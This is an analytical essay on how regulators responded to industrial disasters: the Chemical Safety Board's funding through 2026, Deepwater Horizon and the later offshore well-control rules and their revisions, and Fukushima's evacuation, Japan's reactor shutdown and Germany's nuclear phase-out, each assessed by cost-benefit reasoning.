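The Chemical Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot write rules or fine anyone. Congress created it in 1990, but it did not open until 1998, partly because the Clinton administration thought EPA and OSHA could do the work and tried to cancel its funding. The Trump administration likewise told Dake (2026), in *Longview implosion prompts Rep. Gluesenkamp Perez to fight for chemical safety board's funding*, that the Board duplicates those two agencies, and that it is unconstitutional because the president does not fully control it.

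President Trump has asked Congress to eliminate the Board in every budget he has submitted. Congress had refused every time as of January 2026, when it approved $14 million for the Board for the year (Safety+Health, *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*, 2026). Even with funding, the Board has sometimes fallen behind in its work. Oil & Gas Watch reports that Trump left several of its leadership positions vacant in his first term, and that the Board had 14 unfinished investigations by 2021.

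The White House again requested no money for the Board for 2027. A House bill offered $8 million, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. Then, on May 26, 2026, a tank at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, failed and released a caustic liquid that killed 11 people. An inspection contractor had judged the tank "not fit for continued service" ten months earlier, according to ABC7's *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026). Just over a week after the accident, the House Appropriations Committee adopted an amendment, with votes from both parties, that restored the Board's full $14 million. Its sponsor, Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, represents Longview.

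The committee's decision cost $6 million, which chemical companies did not have to pay. EPA's proposal to withdraw safety requirements costing more than $200 million a year continued on schedule.

The Board's future is unsettled. The Spokesman-Review describes a White House plan to cancel its funding permanently by September 30, 2026. The Board remains open past that date, but Congress has not finished the 2027 spending bills. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reports that the current temporary funding runs out on December 11 and that another extension is the most likely outcome.

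## Deepwater Horizon and offshore drilling rules

On April 20, 2010, the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was finishing an oil well called Macondo, in about 5,000 feet of water off Louisiana. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton had supplied the cement at the bottom of the well. The accident had four main steps:

1. The cement failed to keep oil and gas out of the well.
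2. The crew tested the seal that evening. The pressure readings were abnormal, but BP and Transocean staff settled on a harmless explanation.
3. The crew then replaced heavy drilling mud with seawater. The weight of the mud had been holding the oil and gas down, so they began to rise, and for most of an hour nobody on the rig recognized the signs.
4. Gas reached the rig and exploded. The blowout preventer, a tall stack of valves on the seabed that is meant to close a well in an emergency, did not seal it.

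Eleven workers died, and the well leaked for 87 days. A federal court later found that about 3.2 million barrels of oil had entered the Gulf of Mexico, about 12 times as much as the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled in Alaska in 1989. Deepwater Horizon remains the largest marine oil spill in American history.

As with Three Mile Island, a very similar near miss preceded the accident. In December 2009, the crew of a Transocean rig in the North Sea replaced drilling mud with seawater after a pressure test that seemed to go well. Gas then burst onto the rig, but the crew managed to close the well. Transocean prepared a presentation and a written warning about the event, but neither reached the crew of the Deepwater Horizon.

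### A safety regulator that also sold the leases

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue, and enforced offshore safety rules. In fiscal 2008 it brought in about $23 billion from energy production on land and at sea. Delaying a well for safety reasons also delayed the income from it, which presidents and members of Congress usually asked about.

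The agency's budget reached its lowest point in the mid-1990s, just as companies were moving into much deeper water. Its safety rules had also fallen behind. In 2004, a study for the MMS found that only 3 of 14 new rigs had blowout preventers that could cut drill pipe at the equipment's maximum rated depth. A rule already required companies to show that their preventers could cut the pipe, but the MMS engineer who approved BP's drilling permit told investigators he had not asked for proof.

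In June 2009 the MMS proposed requiring companies to adopt four parts of an industry standard for managing safety, which was then voluntary. Companies objected, and the agency had not finished the rule when the well blew out.

Before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, most people saw little reason for urgency about offshore drilling safety. According to the blog Bud's Offshore Energy, written by a former federal offshore regulator, companies had drilled 25,000 wells in federal waters over the previous 25 years without a death from loss of well control. This was a real achievement, but it also meant that death counts gave almost no warning of the danger. Three weeks before the explosion, President Obama had proposed opening more of the coast to drilling.

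### The moratorium, the breakup and the first rules

In late May 2010 the Interior Department ordered a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling, which idled 33 rigs. A federal judge in New Orleans blocked the moratorium in June, finding that the department had not justified such a broad halt. Several engineers who had reviewed the department's safety report also complained that the report made them appear to support the moratorium. Interior issued a new moratorium in July and lifted it on October 12, but did not approve another deepwater well of the kind the moratorium had covered until the end of February 2011.

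The government estimated that the moratorium would reduce drilling companies' spending in the Gulf by about $1.8 billion and temporarily eliminate 8,000 to 12,000 jobs. Much of that spending was only postponed, so the true loss was smaller. A halt of some kind was easy to defend while nobody knew how to stop a leak at that depth and the available cleanup equipment was already in use. The case for it weakened after BP capped the well in July. The moratorium also imposed losses on companies that had drilled safely.

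Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the breakup of the MMS on May 19, 2010, a month after the explosion. According to the Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, a separate office took over revenue collection in 2010. In 2011 Salazar divided the agency's remaining work between the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handled leasing and environmental reviews, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which handled safety.

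Two rules followed in October 2010. The drilling safety rule required companies to have an engineer certify the design of each well and an independent expert confirm that the blowout preventer could cut the pipe. The government estimated the cost at about $180 million a year. The other rule made companies follow the industry's entire safety management standard, where the MMS had proposed requiring only four parts of it in 2009. Companies had to identify hazards, review changes before making them, train workers and audit the results, much as chemical companies had done since 1992. In 2013 BSEE also required outside auditors and gave any worker the right to stop a dangerous job.

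These rules came much faster than the chemical rules that followed Bhopal. Interior, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1979, already had the legal authority it needed, and the industry had already written the management standard. The spill led Interior to expand a partial proposal into a complete requirement within six months.

### What Congress did not pass

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, passed after the Exxon Valdez spill, made companies pay the full cost of cleaning up a spill from an offshore well. But it limited their liability for other damage, such as fishermen's lost income, to $75 million per accident. The limit does not apply if the company was grossly negligent or broke federal safety rules.

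Senators tried in May 2010 to raise the liability limit to $10 billion, but opponents blocked the bill, arguing that smaller companies could not buy enough insurance. On July 30 the House voted 209 to 193 for a broader bill that would have removed the limit and written the breakup of the MMS into law. BP had capped the well two weeks earlier. Senate leaders put off their own version within days, and it never came to a vote.

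In 2012 Congress passed the RESTORE Act, which sent 80 percent of the water pollution penalties from the spill to the Gulf region. This helped the states with the damage but did not make drilling safer. The Interior Department has since raised the liability limit for offshore spills to match inflation, reaching about $134 million in 2014 and more in later years, but the limit is still a small fraction of the cost of a large spill.

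In January 2011, a presidential commission on the disaster recommended that Congress create a safety agency within the Interior Department, with a director serving a fixed term to protect the agency from political pressure. Congress did not do so, and the division between leasing and safety therefore depended on an order that any later secretary could reverse.

### What the 2016 rule required of blowout preventers

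A blowout preventer has several kinds of valve, some of which close around the drill pipe. The most important in an emergency are the shear rams, pairs of hydraulic steel blades that are supposed to cut through the pipe. At least one pair must then seal the well, and the Deepwater Horizon's preventer had only one pair that could do both. Investigators found that the pipe had buckled and was off center, so the blades could not reach all of it.

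Interior took until April 2016 to finish a rule that dealt fully with this equipment. BSEE's *Well Control Final Rule Fact Sheet* sets out its main demands:

- A preventer used in deep water needs two sets of shear rams, in case one fails, and a way of moving the pipe into the center before cutting it.
- It needs enough stored hydraulic pressure to close the well, and remotely operated vehicles must be able to work certain parts of it.
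- An outside organization must verify that the rams can cut the pipe, using specified tests. Earlier rules required outside verification but did not specify the tests.
- The company must take the preventer apart and inspect it completely at least every five years.
- For the most difficult wells, the company must be able to monitor the operation from shore as it happens.

The rule also set expectations for a safe "drilling margin". A company has to use mud heavy enough to keep oil and gas out of the well, but not so heavy that its pressure cracks the surrounding rock.

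The rule fitted the accident unusually well. The second set of rams and the centering device addressed the way the preventer had failed, and monitoring from shore addressed the crew's failure to notice the rising gas. But monitoring only helps if someone is paying attention, and nobody in BP's Houston office was watching the data it was already receiving from the rig that night. The preventer was the last line of defense, and better equipment would not have corrected the earlier mistakes with the cement and the pressure test. The 2010 rules were more relevant to those mistakes.

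### What the government thought it would cost

BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2016), the economic analysis for the rule, put the cost at $890 million over ten years.

| Requirement | Estimated cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Monitoring wells from shore | $405 million |
| Testing the preventer from both of its control stations | $250 million |
| Testing the emergency systems on seabed preventers | $50 million |
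| New requirements for seabed preventers | $50 million |
| Annual report on the preventer's condition | $49 million |
| Complete inspection every five years | $43 million |
| Everything else | $43 million |

The new preventers look cheap because BSEE counted only costs beyond existing practice. The industry had put two sets of shear rams into its own standard in 2012, so the agency treated most of that expense as something companies would have paid anyway. This method is usual, but it means $890 million understates the cost of the whole response to the spill.

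BSEE also argued that the rule would save the industry money overall. Companies had been testing preventers every 7 days when they repaired or closed wells, and the rule changed this to every 14 days, saving an estimated $150 million a year. GAO's *Department of the Interior, Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement* (2016) reports quantified benefits of $1,147 million over ten years against costs of $686 million, both discounted at 7 percent a year. Nearly all of those benefits came from less frequent testing. They are a poor argument for the rest of the rule, because BSEE could have relaxed the testing without requiring anything new.

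A better test is how many spills the rule would have to prevent. BSEE put the cost of the Deepwater Horizon disaster at more than $40 billion, so cutting the chance of another such spill during the decade by less than two percentage points would cover the cost of the rule. If such a spill would otherwise happen about once every 50 years, the chance of one in a decade is 18 percent, and the rule would need to prevent only about one in ten such spills.

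An industry study cited in the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of the Interior’s Final Rule on Offshore Well Control* estimated that the proposed rule would cost $32 billion over ten years, about 36 times BSEE's figure. To justify that cost, the rule would have to prevent damage equal to most of that from Deepwater Horizon every decade, which is implausible. BSEE replied that critics had included costs companies already bore and the costs of requirements it had since dropped. It also pointed out that one commenter assumed a 20 percent fall in the number of floating rigs without explaining why.

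The industry's later work supports a cost between these two estimates. The American Petroleum Institute's *BSEE Proposed Well Control Rule Revisions Cost and Economic Analysis* estimated in 2018 that a proposed revision would save nearly $1.4 billion over ten years, or about 37 percent of the rule's cost. That implies a total cost of roughly $3.8 billion, about four times the government's estimate but an eighth of the industry's earlier one. At that cost, the rule would need to prevent about half of such spills to break even on them alone. That is demanding but possible, since the rule should also prevent some smaller accidents.

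### The 2019 revision

President Trump ordered a review of the rule in April 2017, a year after BSEE issued it. *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*, from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, cites reporting that the agency had already granted 1,700 waivers by the time the revised rule appeared in May 2019.

BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2019) estimated that the revision would save companies $1.54 billion over ten years. This figure is strange because BSEE had estimated in 2016 that the entire rule would cost $890 million, and the revision changed or added to only 71 of the rule's 342 provisions.

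There are two main explanations. About $919 million of the saving came from letting companies test seabed preventers every 21 days instead of every 14 during drilling. The 14-day interval long predated the 2016 rule, so the revision also removed an earlier precaution. BSEE also said it had underestimated how many seabed preventers needed changes and what those changes would cost. In 2016 it estimated that the new requirements for those preventers and their stored hydraulic pressure would cost about $52 million, but in 2019 it expected that relaxing just some of them would save $369 million. Each estimate suited the administration that published it, so neither deserves much confidence.

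The longer testing interval could be sensible, because frequent tests wear out equipment, as nuclear utilities had found with their diesel generators. But BSEE had considered the same change in 2016 and rejected it because it lacked data showing that preventers would stay as reliable. In 2019 it allowed the change under certain conditions, citing worldwide industry practice. According to the Project On Government Oversight's *Trump Administration Pulls Punches in Drilling Safety Rollback*, the agency did not estimate the cost of any additional spills because it had concluded that the revised rule would be equally safe. The analysis should have tested that conclusion.

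The revision also replaced government-approved inspectors with "independent" ones whom the drilling companies choose and pay. It let companies keep drilling in some cases when the pressure in a well left the safe margin, following a guide written by the industry's trade association. But BSEE dropped several cuts it had proposed in 2018. It kept the requirement that each of the two sets of shear rams be able to cut the pipe without the other, and most of the requirements for centering the pipe. Randall Luthi, who led an offshore industry association, said in WorkBoat's *BSEE issues revised well control rule* that the changes left the original rule "largely intact". Environmental groups said BSEE was gutting the rule, but Luthi's description was more accurate for the equipment that failed at Macondo.

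### From the 2023 revision to late 2026

The Biden administration tightened the rule again in August 2023. The Interior Department announced that blowout preventers must always be able to close and seal the well. Offshore's *New Final Well Control Rule takes effect in October* lists smaller changes, such as reporting equipment failures to BSEE as well as to an outside organization, and starting to investigate a failure within 90 days. The new rule kept the 21-day testing interval, which was the largest saving from 2019.

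In February 2026, the second Trump administration proposed changes much smaller than its promises of deregulation might suggest. Companies would have 120 days to start investigating a failed blowout preventer, would no longer have to send some reports twice, and would keep their inspectors' qualifications on file instead of submitting them. The Federal Register (2026) puts the saving at $434,412 over ten years for the whole industry. A single deepwater rig can cost more than that to run for a day. The comment period ended in March, and the proposal does not appear to have been finalized.

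BSEE (2025) planned to adopt a newer edition of the safety management standard that adds ways to manage risk. But in August 2026, the Interior Department proposed easing a separate 2016 rule on exploratory drilling in the Arctic, including its requirements for monitoring blowout preventers from shore.

The breakup of the MMS has not lasted as well as the equipment rules. On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order merging the leasing and safety bureaus, which had been separate for less than 15 years, into a Marine Minerals Administration (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The office that collects revenue remains independent, so the order does not completely recreate the MMS.

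In the order, Burgum argues that the disaster's root causes were mainly company failures rather than the government agency's structure. He says having two bureaus duplicated managers, computer systems and support staff, and that the post-spill safety rules remain in force. NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* cites the presidential commission's finding that combining leasing with safety oversight created dangerous conflicts of interest. Democrats in Congress have asked the Government Accountability Office to investigate whether Interior is "collapsing the firewall between resource development and independent safety oversight", according to Northey and Stevenson (2026), in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*.

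Companies caused the blowout, as Burgum says, but a safety regulator exists to catch companies' mistakes, so their fault is a weak argument for putting the regulator under the same director as leasing. Keeping the revenue office separate solves only part of the problem, since a director whose job is to expand leasing still has a reason to avoid delays. It is harder to show that separating safety from leasing prevented any accidents. The merger could be harmless if safety officials keep their own budget and the power to stop a well. The order gives the new director nine months to settle how the agency is organized, including who has authority over safety enforcement.

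### BP's bill compared with the rules

BP reported that the disaster had cost it $67 billion by the end of 2018. That is about 75 times the government's estimate of the 2016 rule's cost and more than twice the industry's highest estimate. By 2016 the company had spent more than $14 billion on spill response and cleanup and had agreed to pay federal, state and local governments more than $14 billion in a settlement. It also expected to pay businesses and other private claimants at least $12.4 billion.

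The $75 million liability limit hardly protected BP. The company waived it soon after the spill, under intense political pressure, and it would have lost that protection anyway when a federal judge found it grossly negligent in 2014. Other large oil companies could see that a similar accident might cost them tens of billions of dollars despite the limit.

Fear of liability probably changed companies' behavior. In July 2010, before the new rules, four of the largest companies promised $1 billion for a shared system to contain deepwater leaks. The industry added a second set of shear rams to its own standard more than three years before the government required it. But companies also expected regulation, and Interior soon required them to show that they could contain a leak before they could drill. Because the same event caused both the fear of liability and the pressure from the government,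 it is very hard to tell how much each contributed.

Liability has been a poor substitute for rules, though. BP already faced potential liability for most of these costs before April 2010, and it had paid well over $1 billion to victims of a 2005 explosion that killed 15 workers at its Texas City refinery. The threat of another large bill did not make its managers careful enough at Macondo. Managers may ignore a cost they think is almost certain never to arise.

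Many offshore companies could not pay for a $40 billion spill. In 2019 BSEE counted 69 companies with active drilling or well operations offshore, and 48 of them were small by the government's definition. A small company that caused a spill that large would go bankrupt and leave others to bear most of the damage, so it has too little financial reason to prevent one. For the largest companies, BP's losses may well have encouraged more caution than any single rule did. The rules matter most for companies with less to lose, and for precautions that even a large company might postpone.

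### Did safety effort fall as the spill receded?

Offshore drilling rules became stricter for the first six years after the 2010 spill. This may be why Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, looks too pessimistic in asking whether the spill had brought only "limited/cosmetic change". The rules began to loosen in 2017, though those for blowout preventers were only partly loosened.

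Companies lost control of wells 8 times in 2013 and 7 times in 2014, which BSEE considered about the same as before the spill. The presidential commission had counted 79 such events in the Gulf from 1996 to 2009, or five to six a year. Companies were also drilling fewer wells. They had averaged 1,000 a year before the spill, and BSEE expected about 320 a year after 2016. The rate per well had therefore probably risen, although more of the wells were in deep water, where drilling is harder, and companies may have become better at reporting problems. There were too few accidents to show that the 2010 rules failed, but the figures are no evidence that the rules had made blowouts much less common by 2014.

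The Interior Department carried out about 11,980 inspections of oil and gas structures in 2025, when it oversaw nearly 1,300 offshore structures. That total is high enough to rule out a collapse in enforcement, but it does not show how thorough the inspections were. Companies' safety efforts are harder to track than the government's because companies do not publish what they spend on safety.

The clearest risk of a decline comes from the regulator's resources. Interior's 2027 budget cuts staff, funding and oil spill research, according to an Energy Central summary of an E&E News report. The new agency is also supposed to manage a large expansion of drilling in the Gulf and Alaska and start the country's first offshore mining industry.

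## Fukushima and the problem of overreaction

Most of what American officials required after Three Mile Island and Deepwater Horizon was expensive but defensible given what they knew. The responses to the 2011 Fukushima accident are the main example of overreaction, because they may have killed more people than the accident did.

On March 11, 2011, one of the largest earthquakes ever recorded sent a tsunami about 14 meters high into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's northeast coast. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had designed it for a wave less than half that height. In 2008, the company's staff had calculated that a wave of more than 15 meters was possible. The water flooded the emergency generators, the cooling failed, and fuel melted in three reactors.

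The earthquake and tsunami left more than 18,000 people dead or missing. Radiation has done far less harm. Japan's government has attributed one worker's death from lung cancer to radiation exposure. In a widely cited projection, John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson estimated about 130 eventual cancer deaths, with a range from 15 to 1,100.

After the accident, Japan evacuated the area around the plant and stopped using its other reactors, and Germany decided to close its own reactors. The case for each of these three decisions is quite different, though people often praise or condemn them together.

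### Testing for overreaction

Whether a response was an overreaction depends on what officials knew when they chose it, so a good choice can look bad afterward. Suppose a damaged reactor has one chance in ten of releasing enough radiation to kill 10,000 people in a nearby town, and that evacuating the town would kill 500 frail residents. Not evacuating would cause 1,000 deaths on average, so evacuation is the right choice. But nine times out of ten the large release never comes, and the evacuation looks as if it killed 500 people for nothing. Hindsight can also make any precaution that would have prevented an accident seem worthwhile, including some that weren't justified by what was known beforehand.

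*Nuclear accidents and Resilient societies* draws the same distinction between judging costs before and after an accident. It also notes that economists normally estimate the probability of an accident from how often it has happened, which is hard to do for nuclear catastrophes. It is often easier to ask, as with the blowout preventer rule, how likely an accident would have to be to justify the cost of a response, and whether anyone could reasonably have believed it was that likely.

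People and companies can reasonably spend somewhat more than the expected loss to avoid ruin. In Hazards Forum's *Managing the risks and consequences of a large polluting accident*, the risk researcher Philip Thomas applies this idea to BP's Macondo well and concludes that BP should have been willing to spend well above its expected loss to prevent the spill, but only up to a definite limit.

A response should also be better than the cheaper alternatives. Balleisen advises governments facing a crisis to consider the full range of policies and the new risks each would create. A six-month halt to inspect reactors, for example, might be sensible even if a four-year halt is not.

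### The evacuation

The government first ordered people within 3 kilometers of the plant to leave, and within about a day extended the order to 10 and then 20 kilometers. Some people had to move several times. In April the government added more distant areas to the northwest where radiation was high. About 160,000 people eventually left their homes, including many who had not been ordered to.

The evacuation was most dangerous for people who were already ill. More than 50 hospital patients and nursing home residents died during the move or soon afterward, some after hours on buses without medical care. Other evacuees died over the following months and years, after losing their usual care or while living in temporary housing.

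*Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* gives at least 573 deaths from the evacuation, and a later newspaper count reached 1,232 by March 2015. These figures depend on local panels that decide whether a death was related to the disaster, partly so that families can receive compensation. The panels may have been generous, and some of the dead had also lived through the earthquake and tsunami. Still, the tsunami killed several times as many people in neighboring Miyagi as in Fukushima, but Miyagi has certified fewer than half as many later deaths. The nuclear evacuation probably explains much of the difference.

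Waddington, Thomas, Taylor and colleagues (2017), in *J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents*, examined whether the long-term relocation was worthwhile. The J-value compares what a safety measure costs with the most it would be worth paying for the life expectancy it saves:

J = actual cost of the measure ÷ maximum justified cost

The J-value is the cost of a safety measure divided by the maximum that is reasonable to spend on it. That maximum comes from an estimate of how much income people would give up for a longer life. A J-value above 1 means the measure costs too much for its health benefit.

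By this standard, Waddington and colleagues could not justify the long-term relocation of any of the 160,000 people who left the Fukushima area. They could justify moving between 26 and 62 percent of the roughly 115,000 people relocated in 1986 after the Chernobyl accident in Soviet Ukraine, which released much more radiation, but none of the 220,000 moved after 1990. *For The First Time, World Learns Truth About Risk Of Nuclear*, a summary of the work by the pro-nuclear group Generation Atomic, says that people who stayed in the worst-affected Fukushima town would have lost less life expectancy than Londoners lose to air pollution.

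The finding concerns permanent or years-long relocation and is much less useful for judging the first few days. In March 2011 nobody knew whether the reactors would get worse or whether the used fuel stored beside them would catch fire. The head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission gave the prime minister a worst-case scenario in which people might have had to leave areas as far away as Tokyo. Given that danger, a fast evacuation of the nearest towns was reasonable, even though Ten Hoeve and Jacobson later estimated that it had prevented at most 245 deaths from radiation. But it was unreasonable to move hospital patients without doctors or a destination, because the journey was much more dangerous for them than several more days indoors.

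The case for keeping people away weakened as the reactors cooled and officials measured the contamination. According to South West Nuclear Hub's *Homes should not be abandoned after a big nuclear accident*, about 85,000 of the 111,000 people the government had moved were still away after four and a half years. For most of them, this looks like an overreaction, at least as a health measure. But the J-value compares only the health benefit with the cost, and many families had other reasons not to return to a town without shops, schools or neighbors. The historians and social scientists Kasperski, Kuchinskaya and Josephson criticized the analysis in the same journal, and its authors defended it in a 2018 reply.

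### Japan's idle reactors

Japan's nuclear plants shut down after the Fukushima accident without a law requiring it. Reactors in Japan have to stop for inspection about every 13 months, and the government and local governors would not let them restart. The last running reactor stopped in May 2012. Two ran again for just over a year, and then Japan had no nuclear power from September 2013 until August 2015.

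Before the Fukushima accident, nuclear plants produced about 30 percent of Japan's electricity. Power companies replaced that output mostly with imported gas, oil and coal. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) studied how the resulting rise in electricity prices affected people's health.

They used differences in electricity prices between regions. Each region had a single power company, which needed the government's permission to raise its prices. In Tokyo, where 28 percent of electricity had been nuclear, household prices rose 38 percent between January 2011 and December 2014. In Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, they rose only 14 percent. The researchers compared monthly deaths in 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014, allowing for each city's usual seasonal pattern and for anything that affected the whole country in a given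 month. They found that a 10 percent increase in price cut household electricity use by about 3 percent. Most Japanese homes use electric heating, so some people had colder homes in winter.

They reached their estimate of deaths in five steps:

1. An extra hour below freezing raised the death rate by about 0.028 percent, compared with an hour at 15 to 19°C. This implied 1,683 deaths a year in the 21 cities from freezing temperatures.
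2. A 10 percent increase in electricity prices raised the effect of each freezing hour by about 0.01 percentage points, or roughly a third.
3. Prices rose by an average of 5.8 percent a year. Using separate estimates for each age group, the authors attributed 320 of the 1,683 yearly deaths to the increase.
4. Over the four years from 2011 to 2014, this came to 320 × 4 = 1,280 deaths.
5. The cities had 28 percent of Japan's population, so the national total would be 1,280 ÷ 0.28, or over 4,500 deaths.

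The last step is the easiest to question, because it assumes that the rest of Japan had the same temperatures as these cities, which themselves differ widely. Sapporo, on the northern island of Hokkaido, had about 2,011 freezing hours a year, while cities in the Tokyo region had 43. Sapporo had about 1.9 million of the 35 million people in the study, but by a rough calculation it accounts for around 60 percent of their total exposure to freezing hours. Many people there heat with kerosene, so the price of electricity should matter less. The effect of each freezing hour remained in the analysis without Hokkaido, but the other cities have few such hours.

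A more serious problem is that the total includes only freezing hours. Temperatures between 0 and 4°C also raised the death rate, by almost as much per hour, and the cities had about five times as many of those hours. If expensive electricity makes cold weather more dangerous, we would expect higher prices to increase deaths in that range too. But the estimated effect there was slightly negative, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero. With those hours included, the overall effect could be either positive or negative. Higher prices plausibly killed some people, and other research on heating costs supports the idea, but the 4,500 figure is unreliable.

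On the other hand, the estimate leaves out deaths from the pollution that the extra coal, oil and gas produced. It also leaves out any deaths caused by campaigns to save electricity, which another study linked to higher mortality in hot weather.

Neidell and colleagues compare their result with the deaths from the accident and the evacuation. This comparison does not tell us whether the shutdown was an overreaction, because stopping the other reactors could not undo an accident that had already happened. The shutdown's benefit was a lower chance of another accident, so we should weigh its cost against that reduction in risk.

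Japan's industry ministry estimated that replacing nuclear power cost an average of 3.1 trillion yen a year from 2011 to 2014, or 0.65 percent of national income, partly because oil was unusually expensive. The government later put the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen. To pay for itself, the shutdown would therefore have had to prevent an accident of that size about every seven years, while Japan had had one in about 45 years of commercial nuclear power. The accident was good reason to think the risk was higher than the industry had claimed, but probably not that it was six times the historical rate, especially once companies added emergency pumps and generators.

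A short halt is much easier to defend. A six-month halt would have cost about 1.5 trillion yen, which would have been worthwhile if inspections and quick repairs reduced the chance of another such accident by 7 or 8 percentage points over the remaining life of the reactors. TEPCO had ignored a warning about its own plant, and nobody could be sure that other companies had not done the same. The mistake was to stop the reactors without a way to decide which ones could safely restart.

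### Restarts and upgrades by 2026

Part of the delay came from the need for a regulator that people could trust. Before the accident, the nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, a weakness it shared with the American agency that sold offshore leases. Parliament replaced it with an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority in 2012. The new agency issued much stricter standards in July 2013 and applied them to existing plants. Companies had to prepare for larger earthquakes and tsunamis, add backup power and cooling, and build a separate control center in case of a terrorist attack.

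These standards fit the cause of the accident well, but meeting them is very expensive. By 2020, the companies expected to spend more than 5 trillion yen (about $50 billion), according to Japanese press tallies of their estimates. That was several times what they had expected in 2013. But 5 trillion yen is less than Japan spent on replacing nuclear power over two years, so its delay in approving reactors probably cost more than the equipment the standards required.

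In January 2026, TEPCO restarted a reactor for the first time since the accident, at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant northwest of Tokyo. This brought the number of restarted reactors to 15 of the 33 still considered usable. The company had spent about 1.2 trillion yen on upgrades at the plant. The regulator had approved the reactor's safety design in 2017 but then barred the plant from operating for more than two years because of security failures. The local government consented only in late 2025.

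The regulator has also had good reasons to withhold approval. In 2024 it rejected a reactor for the first time, at Tsuruga on the west coast, because there might be an active fault under it. In January 2026 another company, Chubu Electric, admitted that it might have selected earthquake data that understated the danger to its Hamaoka plant, and the regulator stopped reviewing the plant. These cases are evidence against calling the whole 15-year delay an overreaction.

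Japan's government has become much friendlier to nuclear power. A 2023 law lets some reactors run for more than 60 years by not counting the time they spent idle. In 2025 the government dropped its promise to reduce dependence on nuclear power as much as possible, and it now wants nuclear plants to supply about 20 percent of electricity in 2040. But the rules on earthquakes and tsunamis remain in force.

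### Germany's phase-out

Germany's reactors faced no threat from tsunamis, but the government acted within days. It took eight older reactors offline for testing in March 2011, and by the end of May it had decided to close those eight permanently and the other nine by 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, after a short extension during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

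Germany's reactor safety commission reported in May 2011 that the country's plants were better protected against flooding and loss of power than Fukushima Daiichi. The accident therefore revealed little about the German plants, although it showed that an advanced country with experienced engineers could have a meltdown.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what the closures cost. They trained a machine learning model on hourly records of each plant's output, along with data on electricity demand, fuel prices, renewable output and transmission limits. They then used the model to predict how much other power plants would produce with the closures and without them. The data covered 2010 to 2019 (Deschenes 2022, *Out of phase*).

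Coal plants and imports replaced most of the electricity lost when Germany closed nuclear plants after Fukushima. "The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out" estimates that the closures cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because pollution from burning more coal shortened people's lives. It concludes that officials would have had to greatly overestimate the likelihood or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile.

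Many people still cite a higher figure from the 2020 working paper by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, which put the cost of the closures at $12 billion a year. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) helped spread that figure and the paper's estimate of 1,100 additional deaths a year. Later that year, Jarvis (2020), in *Studies in Empirical Policy Evaluation*, gave a main estimate of about €3 billion and a range from €1 billion to €8 billion. The range depends on the value placed on avoiding a death and on how far the closures encouraged companies to build more wind and solar power.

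Even €3 billion a year is hard to justify as the price of preventing accidents. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* put the damage from Fukushima at $166 billion, or very roughly €150 billion. At €3 billion a year, the closures would have to prevent an accident of that size every 50 years to cover their cost, and at €8 billion, about every 19 years. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for a combined 14,500 years or so, with two accidents that released very large amounts of radiation, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten German reactors would have one such accident about every 700 years.

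Two accidents are too few to estimate an accident rate reliably, and an accident in the middle of Germany could easily cost more than Fukushima, where the wind carried most of the radiation out to sea. Closing plants early also leaves less nuclear waste to store. But if the closures cost €3 billion a year, an accident would have to be about 14 times as likely or as expensive as this calculation assumes for them to break even. At €1 billion, the bottom of the range in Jarvis's thesis, the factor would be about five, which is more plausible.

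A better defense of the German government is that the phase-out policy predated Fukushima. The 2020 working paper describes how a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had negotiated a complete phase-out around 2000, with the last reactor due to close by about 2022. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, which moved the last closure into the 2030s. After Fukushima, it returned to roughly the earlier date. Compared with the 2000 plan, the 2011 decision mainly closed the older reactors a few years sooner. All the later closures count as a response to Fukushima only when compared with Merkel's extension, which was then a few months old.

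This changes how much of the phase-out's cost we should blame on the accident, but not the total cost. It also suggests that many Germans opposed nuclear power for reasons that a single accident would not have created. In a 2015 survey, 81 percent supported the phase-out. That preference matters in a democracy, although, as Deschenes points out, supporters may not have known much about the costs.

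Gawel and Strunz, in *Why Germany’s decision to phase out nuclear power is smart economics*, defend the policy by arguing that replacing both fossil fuels and nuclear power with renewable energy makes economic sense in the long run. They may be right about the goal, but Germany could have closed its coal plants before its reactors, and most of the deaths in the estimates come from closing the reactors first.

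Any estimate of those deaths depends on what we think replaced the reactors. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), a report by the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet, attributes 24,000 deaths and 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to the phase-out by March 2026. It assumes that fossil fuels, almost entirely coal, replaced the lost electricity. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, which shares two authors with that report, gives 5,800 deaths and 230 million tonnes. Both figures are about four times as large in the WePlanet report, so most of the difference seems to come from estimates of how much extra coal Germany burned. Like Peltzman's estimate of the drugs lost to the 1962 amendments, both results depend on assumptions about what would have happened without the policy.

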